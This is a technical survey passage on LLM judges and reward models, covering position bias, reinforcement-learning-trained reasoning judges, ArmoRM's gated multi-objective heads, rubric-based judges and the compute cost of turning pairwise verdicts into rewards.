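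Recent models still often change their verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict on 24 percent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53 percent. Choosing at random would produce reversals on about 50 percent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot answers containing advertisements, found an average swap error of 31 percent across eight models.

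The direction of the bias also varies. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first response, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), newer models often leaned toward the second. Claude Haiku 4.5's answer changed with the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it chose whichever response came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer changed in only 142, and it chose whichever came second in 68 of those. A correction that works for one judge may therefore make another worse.

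Developers may not need to run every comparison in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict from one order of the responses whether swapping them would flip the verdict. The probe predicted flips better than a baseline without activations for all four judges tested. A developer could use such a probe to choose which pairs to judge again.

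Two responses can be ordered in only two ways, but four can be ordered in 24. A common shortcut is to rotate the list so that each response occupies each position once. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that this misses some order effects. If A benefits from coming before B, B before C, and C before A, the bias remains because rotation preserves the circular order. Including the reversed lists cancels it. On lists of four responses from RewardBench 2, a set of orders that included reversals left the least dependence on order for all five judges.

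Judges that follow written criteria can also be sensitive to the order of the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from one fixed order with rankings from a balanced set of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top-ranked response changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases.

### Training a judge to reason

An answer-only judge has to reach its verdict in one forward pass, while a thinking judge can first work through the problem, check claims and compare the responses in writing. Preference datasets rarely include such reasoning, so developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several reasoning traces for the same pair, each ending in a verdict. A trace gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates the judge from these rewards. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback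 via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that every token in a trace receives the same credit, whether it belongs to a decisive argument or an irrelevant one.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge can be trained this way without human preference labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered each prompt and answered the altered version, which gave a worse response to the original. For 5,000 math problems, the rejected response had a wrong final answer. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judge on each pair in both orders and tested a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6 percent on PPE, a large benchmark of human preferences and verifiable problems, compared with 65.8 percent for the untrained model and 67.9 percent for an earlier judge trained on the same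 data with DPO.

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and compares the responses against them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its solution. Before reinforcement learning, the judge learns to imitate about 8,700 traces written by stronger models. In an ablation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the RewardBench score was 85.8 percent before training and 89.5 after reinforcement learning alone. Adding the criteria and prompt classification raised it to 90.8, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4. Reinforcement learning alone supplied about two thirds of the total gain, although Chen and colleagues call it insufficient.

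Averaged over three benchmarks, RM-R1 scored 81.2 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for an answer-only judge trained on the same data. The difference was only half a point on RewardBench, but 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. These benchmarks are static, so they do not measure which kind of judge trains the better policy.

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to reason for thousands of tokens instead of hundreds. Hong and colleagues sampled several reasoning traces per pair from an existing model and trained the judge on the longest one with the right verdict. Reinforcement learning then trimmed the redundant steps. One version gives a graded verdict from −3 to 3 and receives half the reward if it picks the right winner but the wrong strength. With 6,000 training examples, Think-RM did about 8 percent better on RM-Bench than a Bradley-Terry model and a conventional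 generative judge with voting. Hong and colleagues also used its verdicts to train policies.

DeepSeek-GRM, described by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses and gives each a score from 1 to 10. It earns a reward of +1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. Without the principles, its average over four benchmark sets fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar judge from the same 27-billion-parameter model on all the compatible data:

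| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

The scalar judge did better on both parts of PPE. It led by 6.9 points on problems with verifiable answers, where written reasoning might be expected to help most. Training a judge to reason evidently doesn't guarantee that it does better on reasoning tasks. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-GRM, unlike RM-R1, isn't instructed to solve the problem before judging.

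### Scoring one response at a time

A generative judge can also be pointwise, reading one response and writing a score for it. Training it doesn't require scores from people. Whitehouse and colleagues put the two responses in each preference pair into separate prompts, had the judge score each from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when the preferred response got the higher score. The order of the responses cannot affect the scores, but the judge can give both responses the same score.

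They trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same data. The table gives the accuracy on PPE Correctness that their results imply. A pair is undecided if the pairwise judge changes its verdict when the responses swap order, or if the pointwise judge gives both responses the same score. Accuracy on all pairs is the average over the two orders for pairwise judges, and counts ties as half right for pointwise judges.

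| Judge | Accuracy on all pairs | Undecided pairs | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B, pairwise | 54.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, random order | 58.0 | 36.7 | 60.5 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, both orders | 58.8 | 36.8 | 61.9 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 58.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 58.5 | 9.4 | 59.4 |
| J1 70B, pairwise, both orders | 72.6 | 21.9 | 78.4 |
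| J1 70B, pointwise | 71.9 | 13.7 | 75.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues found that pointwise and pairwise judges have almost the same accuracy on all pairs. They conclude that pointwise judges are better because they decide more pairs correctly under a strict measure that counts every flip and tie as an error. On JudgeBench, a smaller and harder test, the pointwise judge was about 3 points ahead at 8 billion parameters and 2.5 behind at 70 billion. Seeing both responses at once therefore helped these thinking judges little, far less than the 8-point gap in Dong and colleagues' reasoning results would suggest.

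The consistency reward made verdicts steadier but no more accurate. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, dropping flipped pairs raised label accuracy from 72.6 to 78.4 percent and discarded 22 percent of the pairs. That looks worthwhile for DPO if the developer has prompts to spare. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, it discarded more than a third of the pairs and raised accuracy by only 3 points.

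Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise as well, because it gives each response its own score. But it reads all the responses together, so a response's score can depend on the others and on their order. Such a judge can rank a whole list in one pass, but it lacks the built-in consistency of J1's pointwise version.

### Voting over several judgments

An answer-only judge gives a graded preference through p_A and p_B. A thinking judge's reasoning usually settles on one response before the verdict, so the probability of the chosen letter is often close to 1. This is a problem if a developer wants to use that probability as a reward. Sampling several traces and counting the verdicts gives a better measure of uncertainty. If 24 of 32 traces end in a verdict for A, the estimated preference for A is 75 percent, and the majority verdict is A.

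Taking 32 votes raised the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge's accuracy on PPE only from 59.8 to 61.3 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter judge's from 69.6 to 70.4 percent. By comparison, a judge that was right 60 percent of the time on every pair would be right about 87 percent of the time after 31 independent votes. The actual gains are smaller because accuracy varies from pair to pair, and voting removes only random errors. If a judge reaches the right verdict in 80 percent of its traces for one pair and 20 percent for another, voting makes it almost always right on the first and almost always wrong on the second.

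DeepSeek-GRM votes by adding up each response's scores across sampled traces. Summing also breaks ties, since two responses that both get a 7 in one trace might total 56 and 53 over eight. The responses are reshuffled for each trace, which reduces position bias, and each trace starts from its own set of principles. The average benchmark score rose from 67.9 with one sampled trace to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32.

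Liu and colleagues improved on this by adding a second judge, a scalar model trained to predict whether a critique leads to the correct ranking. It discards the half of the traces it rates lowest before the votes are added up. With this filter, eight traces scored 72.0, better than 32 unfiltered traces, and 32 scored 72.8. On PPE Correctness, however, the filtered vote over 32 traces scored 63.2 percent, below the scalar judge's 66.7.

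### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

When only the verdict is rewarded, a judge comparing two responses can earn the full reward with bad reasoning. It can praise the better response for its formatting and overlook the factual error in the other one. Even a judge that guesses is right half the time, whereas faulty reasoning in math rarely arrives at the right number, which is why rewarding only the final answer works well there. *Judging the Justification* (2026) observes that two judges that are equally likely to name the right winner receive the same reward, however much their reasons differ.

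*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often judges reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. A sound critique can raise different points from the human one, so these figures may overstate the problem.

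The researchers then trained a judge, RM-NLHF, on both the verdict and the critique. GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from the human critique and the judge's, and computes their F1 score, which is high only if the judge covers the human arguments and adds few of its own. The critique reward, R_c, is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The total reward for a properly formatted judgment is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda R_c & \text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

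where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the critique. They tested this check on 49 critiques that they had labeled by hand. It agreed with their labels 86 percent of the time, while asking GPT-5-mini directly whether a critique was correct managed only 49 percent. Rewarding coverage alone tended to cause reward hacking, which is why they used F1.

Most preference data has no human critiques. When the researchers rewarded critiques on the pairs that had human ones and only verdicts on the rest, the judge did worse than when they rewarded only verdicts on every pair. They then trained a scalar model, MetaRM, on the human critiques to predict the reward for the other pairs. The judge's critiques change during training, so the researchers updated MetaRM at every step. Without these updates, its accuracy gradually declined.

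The critique reward improved verdicts modestly. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4 percent with it and 61.6 percent without it. (The paper reports 64.8 for the first figure, but its seven results average 63.4.) The critiques themselves changed more. The judge trained on verdicts alone relied on generic words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while RM-NLHF more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable", and it used almost three times as many different adjectives and verbs.

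Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, provide stronger evidence that verdict-only training can damage reasoning. Their judge, RightDiff, first lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, applies them to both responses and gives a verdict. For each training pair, a larger model had already written reference differences and criteria, which Chen and colleagues kept only if that model also reached the correct verdict. The reward is

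$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times R_{\text{align}}$$

where R_verdict is 1 or 0 and R_align measures how much of the reference evidence the judge found. A correct verdict with no matching evidence earns nothing, whereas RM-NLHF would still give it 1. To stop the judge from collecting matches with vague or endless lists, each claim can match only one reference item, and claims beyond the number of reference items don't count.

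The 8-billion-parameter judge had three versions:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, unmatched evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Plus verdict reward | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Plus verdict and evidence reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

The last column favors RightDiff because it was rewarded in training for matching the same kind of evidence. The RM-Bench results are more independent. Training on verdicts alone improved the judge on RewardBench but made it worse on RM-Bench, probably because it relied more on style. Adding the evidence reward improved both results. Such shortcuts are likely to do more harm in an online loop than on a static benchmark, since the policy can learn to produce whatever surface features the judge rewards.

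*Judging the Justification* (2026) scores each critique on whether it is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict. When every sampled verdict is correct, GRPO with a verdict-only reward has nothing to learn from, but these scores still separate better critiques from worse ones for DPO. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a verifier check a critique against points drawn from human explanations. The judge then uses the points it missed to revise its critique and verdict, without seeing the correct answer.

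## Multi-objective reward heads combined by a gate

A scalar judge outputs only a score, so when it rates a long answer highly, the developer cannot tell whether the score reflects helpfulness or length. A multi-objective reward model scores several qualities separately and then combines the scores. Meta built a simple forerunner for Llama 2 in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a single model that scores 19 qualities and uses a gate to set the weight of each one for a given prompt.

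Multi-objective reward heads are meant to let developers see what makes up a score and change it. If 60 percent of a score came from length, for instance, a developer could remove that part. The heads are also meant to learn from the size of the difference between two ratings, which preference pairs discard.

### From 19 ratings to one score

ArmoRM starts from the scalar judge that Dong and colleagues describe in *RLHF Workflow*. Wang and colleagues removed its output head and froze the rest of the network, the backbone. A linear layer W turns the last token's hidden state, h(x, y), into 19 scores, and regression fits W to ratings:

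$$\min_{W}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^{\top}h(x,y)-q\big\|_2^2$$

Here q is the list of ratings that a response received. The ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. HelpSteer supplies five heads (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), UltraFeedback another five, and CodeUltraFeedback five more for code. Three other datasets each supply one head for general quality, and BeaverTails supplies the only safety head. The eighth dataset, on math, shares a head with UltraFeedback.

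All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. Some heads nearly duplicate each other, such as the two for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters differed. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback using different instructions.

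Because the backbone never changes, Wang and colleagues could compute every hidden state once, save it, and fit the heads by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. For the same reason, the heads can only use information that was already in the original scalar judge's hidden states.

Most of the heads turned out to be strongly correlated with verbosity. The next step therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each head:

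$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verb}},\qquad\text{with }\lambda_i\text{ chosen so that }\;\mathrm{Corr}(r_i',\,r_{\text{verb}})=0$$

With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score, which is the slope of the line that predicts the other score from verbosity. If helpfulness rises by 0.5 on average for each point of verbosity, λ is 0.5, and a response that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity gets an adjusted helpfulness score of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, and measured it on UltraFeedback.

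This correction gives each head its own penalty, so it is more targeted than subtracting a fixed amount per character. But it only guarantees zero correlation with length on UltraFeedback's responses, and an online policy soon produces different ones. It also removes any part of helpfulness that comes from giving more detail.

The gate then sets the weights. It is a small network with three hidden layers, and its only input is h(x), the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A softmax makes its 19 outputs non-negative and makes them add up to one. The final score is the weighted sum:

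$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y)$$

The verbosity correction comes before the gate because the gate's weights cannot be negative, so the gate could not subtract verbosity itself. The gate adds almost no computation because the backbone processes text from left to right and computes h(x) before it reaches the response.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze everything else and used the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million pairs from ten preference datasets:

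$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)]\big)$$

The β here is a learned scale that starts at 100 and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The heads predict ratings between 0 and 1, so the gaps between responses are small and need to be scaled up. A gap of 0.02 would mean a 50.5 percent preference without the scale and 88 percent with β = 100.

Wang and colleagues call this design a mixture of experts. In large language models, that term usually describes a sparse network, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. ArmoRM computes all 19 heads for every response, and the gate only weights their scores.

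### The gate changes the criteria between prompts, not between responses

Suppose response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a prompt that could easily draw out a harmful answer, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, so B wins by 0.82 to 0.34. For a math question, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, so A wins by 0.83 to 0.54. A wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.64.

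Both responses to a prompt get the same weights, because the gate has no access to the responses. Substituting the formulas into each other shows what follows from this:

$$R(x,y)=\tilde w(x)^{\top}h(x,y),\qquad \tilde w(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(w_i-\lambda_i\,w_{\text{verb}}\big)$$

where w_i is the column of W for head i. For any one prompt, w̃ is a fixed vector, so ArmoRM is a scalar reward model whose output head changes from prompt to prompt. Like any scalar judge, it is cheap to run and always ranks responses in a consistent (transitive) order, so it cannot represent a preference cycle, despite its 19 heads. For that, the weights would have to depend on which two responses it is comparing.

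The gate also sets the weight on safety before there is a response to judge. If a harmless-looking prompt gets a dangerous answer, the safety head's low score may hardly affect the total, as with response A on the math question.

Developers can also set the weights themselves. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) skips the gate and trains small policies on equal mixes of two ArmoRM heads, such as honesty and safety. *ENCORE* (2025) describes safety judges that typically combine their heads with fixed weights. *IntelliAsk* (2026) still puts several heads on one frozen language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge research questions, but each head is a small Transformer instead of a linear layer.

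### Do the heads help, or the extra data?

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the scalar judge it was built from. Wang and colleagues credit the heads and the gate for the improvement. But ArmoRM was also trained on hundreds of thousands of ratings and a million preference pairs, and they report no experiment that separates the effect of the design from that of the data. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry head to the gate's training pairs, using the same frozen backbone, would be one way to separate them.

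The closest test comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their model, SMORM, has a Bradley-Terry head trained on preference pairs and a set of regression heads trained on ratings. Unlike in ArmoRM, the backbone is trainable, and both losses update it. These are RewardBench scores with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

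| Training | Head used for scoring | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Bradley-Terry | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Ratings only | Average of regression heads | 55.8 | 50.6 |
| Both | Bradley-Terry | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Both | Average of regression heads | 65.4 | 63.6 |

Regression heads on their own did worse than a plain scalar judge, and in one case barely better than chance. Training on both kinds of data improved both kinds of head, but it also used more data. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 responses already in the preference data, so the regression heads added ratings but no new text. They then trained policies with PPO and also tried picking the best of many samples. The gold evaluator's scores rose more with SMORM than with any other judge they compared.

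So ratings can help even without new responses. But SMORM worked about as well when Zhang and colleagues scored responses with only the Bradley-Terry head. The ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the backbone's hidden states during training, which cannot happen in ArmoRM because its backbone is frozen. Weak heads can also make a judge worse. Averaging a scalar judge with a separately trained multi-objective one did worse than the scalar judge alone at picking the best of many samples.

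The amount of rating data seems less important. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with its own gate matched ArmoRM on RewardBench using 20,000 rated examples, about a thirtieth as many as ArmoRM used. SMORM also started from a newer Llama model and used different preference pairs, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two designs.

### Regression against Bradley-Terry on the same data

A fair comparison of the two training methods needs ratings and preferences for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both at Nvidia for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters first scored each response in a pair from 0 to 4 on five qualities, then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team removed pairs on which raters disagreed, leaving about 7,000.

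The Nvidia team trained judges from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Besides the plain Bradley-Terry loss and Llama 2's version with a margin, they tried a scaled version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how much better the preferred response was. This works like repeating the clearer pairs in the training data. Unlike the margin, it doesn't require the scores to differ by any particular amount.

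| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2 |
| Answer-only pairwise judge | 90.0 |

The best regression judge and the best Bradley-Terry judge trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, or about nine of its 2,985 pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that the choice of method matters little as long as training uses the strength of each preference. The Nvidia team also picked checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, so small differences in the table are even less reliable than they seem.

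The five-head judge scored 0.6 points lower on RewardBench than helpfulness alone, even though the team chose the five weights by searching for the best combination on RewardBench itself. This is the more awkward result for ArmoRM, but the weights were the same for every prompt, so the comparison does not test a gate.

Ratings and preferences contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time. This may be why training on ratings and then on preferences gave the best result. The reverse order did worse than either method alone. ArmoRM also uses that order, but it trains only a linear layer in its regression stage.

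Regression also provides a fixed zero point, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. A predicted helpfulness of 3 out of 4 means "mostly helpful" on any prompt, so a developer can discard every response below a cutoff. By contrast, Nvidia's best Bradley-Terry judge gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response at −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one.

### How interpretable are the heads?

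The last step of ArmoRM's calculation is transparent. For each judgment, a developer can read off 19 scores and 19 weights, and multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the exact total. The head named "honesty" predicts the honesty ratings that GPT-4 gave to responses in UltraFeedback, including any mistakes GPT-4 made consistently. The scores and weights don't show whether the head measures honesty itself, and Wang and colleagues did not test this.

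*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with the 2024 Skywork judge, a scalar model of the same size, on about 700 RewardBench pairs covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. At each layer, it projected the hidden state onto the direction of the reward head and measured the gap between the two responses. In the Skywork judge, the gap reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network for all four kinds of pair. In ArmoRM, this happened earlier, between 64 and 78 percent of the way through, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

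The two models also differed in which components contributed most to the score. For Skywork, the ten largest contributors were nearly the same for all four kinds of pair, with an average overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical sets. For ArmoRM, the average overlaps were between 0.50 and 0.58. ArmoRM therefore seems to process different kinds of pair somewhat differently, as a model with separate heads should.

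Nadaf's findings are less encouraging for interpretability. He extracted directions in the hidden state for six concepts, including helpfulness, verbosity and confidence. Their cosine similarity with the reward direction was as high as 0.34 in Skywork but never above 0.08 in ArmoRM. He also replaced each component's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one, to test which components the score depends on. A component's apparent contribution did not predict the effect of replacing it. The rank correlation was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork, so an explanation based on contributions alone could identify the wrong parts of either model.

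These results are weak evidence about the individual heads. To get a single reward direction for ArmoRM, Nadaf averaged the vectors of all 19 heads without the gate. An average that mixes safety with code style could easily match no concept well, even if each head matched its own. The replacement test used only one pair for each of three categories. His bias tests were just as small. ArmoRM was almost neutral on length, which is the purpose of the verbosity correction, but that result is based on three pairs.

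### Written criteria instead of fixed heads

ArmoRM's list of qualities is fixed when training ends, so no head scores the rhyme scheme when a prompt asks for a limerick. Recent work replaces the heads with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model writes for each case and a generative judge applies.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. One writes criteria for the prompt, and the other checks each response against them separately. The score has the same form as ArmoRM's:

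$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and a_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. With five equally weighted criteria, only six scores are possible, so many responses tie. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace a_k with the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, this correctly resolved 98 of 140 ties and preserved 305 of 312 verdicts that were already right.

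After a short stage of imitation, training needs only preference pairs and alternates between the judge and the criteria writer. The judge receives a reward when it scores the preferred response above the rejected response's average score, or the rejected response below the preferred response's average score. The criteria writer receives a reward when the judge, using its criteria, ranks the preferred response higher. Long or repetitive lists of criteria reduce this reward.

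Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on their judge's labels. The policy averaged 50.7 across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for a policy trained on ArmoRM's labels and 41.0 before training. They took the ArmoRM figure from earlier papers, so the training may have differed in other ways.

The Open Rubric System (OpenRS), from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, writes new criteria for every pair of responses. An unmodified language model first lists the differences between the two, then turns them into weighted criteria, following a general guide to what good criteria look like. For each criterion, it gives a verdict v_k from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better). Ordinary code, not the model, computes the result:

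$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If accuracy has weight 3 and tone weight 1, a response that is slightly less accurate but has a much better tone gets (−3 + 2)/4 = −0.25 and narrowly loses. Because the criteria and weights can change from pair to pair, OpenRS can represent the preference cycles that ArmoRM cannot. It also needs more compute than ArmoRM because the judge writes an analysis of every pair.

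OpenRS scored higher when the model saw the responses before choosing the criteria. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2. The score fell to 86.2 when Jia and colleagues had the model write criteria from the prompt alone, and to 88.9 when it could see both responses but didn't list their differences first. With the experts' first draft of the general guide, the score was 85.4; an automated search over edits produced the final version. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on the same benchmark, below even the 2024 Skywork judge.

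Model size explains part of OpenRS's lead. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 75.1 on RewardBench 2, about 3 points below the Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar judge built on the same model. On RM-Bench, however, OpenRS scored 92.4 against 82.6, without training the judge.

Jia and colleagues also trained a large policy twice, once with OpenRS and once with a scalar reward model, keeping everything else the same. The average over five benchmarks was 71.3 with OpenRS and 68.4 with the scalar model. Most of the difference comes from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without it, the averages are 75.6 and 74.6.

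Written criteria are easier to check than a head's 4,096 weights, and a developer can edit the criteria without retraining anything. But in a weighted average, minor qualities can still outweigh a serious error. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier rubric-based judge comparing two answers about the difference between birding and bird watching. The judge identified one answer as factually wrong, but that answer still won because it met most of the other criteria, such as being concise, well organized and neutral in tone.

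## Turning pairwise verdicts into a training signal, and what it costs

Dong and colleagues kept the scalar judge in their online loop because it took less compute to run and was easier to combine with a length penalty, and because their pairwise judge was clearly better only at reasoning. The extra compute is the most serious objection to a pairwise judge, but how serious depends on what information the training algorithm requires.

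### Counting the calls

The table shows how many times the judge has to run under different schemes when the policy has written 16 responses to a prompt. An anchor is a reference response that the developer prepares in advance.

| Scheme | Judge calls for 16 responses |
|---|---|
| Scalar judge, one score each | 16 |
| Pairwise, every pair once | 120 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 240 |
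| Pairwise, each response against four anchors | 64 |
| Pairwise, each response against the next one in a circle | 16 |
| Pairwise, finding only the best and the worst | 22 |

For a round of 20,000 prompts, comparing every pair in both orders takes 4.8 million calls, while scalar scoring takes 320,000. Each pairwise call also processes two responses instead of one.

But Dong and colleagues' loop trains with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt, so it doesn't need a full ranking. To find those two, a developer can split the 16 responses into eight pairs and compare each pair. The best response must be among the eight winners and the worst among the eight losers. A knockout within each group takes seven more comparisons, for a total of 22. An answer-only judge then processes 44 responses per prompt instead of 16, which is feasible.

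A knockout tournament needs a reliable judge. The best of 16 responses has to win four matches in a row, so if the judge gets each one right 80 percent of the time, the best response wins the tournament only 41 percent of the time. Comparing all pairs is less sensitive to errors, because a wrong verdict against a response removes only one of its 15 possible wins.

Having the judge write out its reasoning can add more time than the extra comparisons do. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter judge at 0.12 seconds for a one-token verdict and 27 seconds for a verdict with reasoning, so one comparison with reasoning takes as long as about 225 without it. The ratio is smaller in a training loop, where a server processes many requests at once. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured 560 seconds per training step for a thinking pairwise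 judge and 133 for a scalar judge of the same size.

### From verdicts to rewards

GRPO and PPO need a numerical reward for every response, so a developer using a pairwise judge has to construct one. The method that takes the least compute is to compare each response with a single reference response and use the probability of the verdict as the reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its baseline. Its reference is a response that the current policy generates by always choosing the most likely next token.

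With a thinking judge, these probabilities are usually too extreme to make a good reward. Wang and colleagues found that 88 percent of the probabilities from a generative judge that rates one response at a time were below 0.1 or above 0.9 after it had reasoned. If the same happens with pairs, two responses that both beat the reference get nearly the same reward, even when one is much better.

Their own method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In one version, the judge compares every pair in the group of m responses, and the reward is

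$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[y_i\succ y_j]$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if y_i wins and 0 if it loses, and α is a scaling factor, set to 0.1. With eight responses, rewards run from 0 to 0.7.

Win counts only partly reflect how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. If the judge is consistent, two responses differ by one win plus one more for each response ranked between them, so a large gap in quality tends to produce a large gap in reward. But the best and second-best responses are always one win apart, whether they differ by a typo or by a wrong answer. However, win counts limit the damage when a judge overrates a response. A scalar judge that gives one response a wildly high score can push every other response below the group average, whereas a pairwise judge that wrongly ranks a response first takes at most one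 win from each of the others.

The other version of RRC replaces the group with n anchors, and the reward is α times the number of anchors that the response beats. Wang and colleagues generate the anchors once, before training, from a fixed reference policy. They argue that anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, so a response's reward could fall even though its quality had not changed. But if the policy improves until every response beats every fixed anchor, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal.

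Wang and colleagues present anchors as needing less computation than comparing all pairs, but their figures are inconsistent. They first describe comparing all pairs of m responses as O(m log m), then as quadratic, and then give the exact count as m(m−1)/2. The exact count is correct and quadratic; m log m is roughly the number of comparisons needed to sort the responses with a consistent judge. Comparing each response with n anchors takes m × n calls, which is fewer only when n is below (m−1)/2. The main experiments used eight responses and eight anchors, which takes 64 calls per prompt, compared with 28 for all pairs.

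Either version can also use majority voting, and eight votes per comparison multiply the number of calls by eight.

### Breaking cycles with Kemeny ranking

When three responses beat each other in a cycle, each gets one win, so win counts give them equal rewards without special treatment. A strict ranking has to contradict at least one verdict, and the Kemeny rule chooses a ranking that agrees with as many verdicts as possible.

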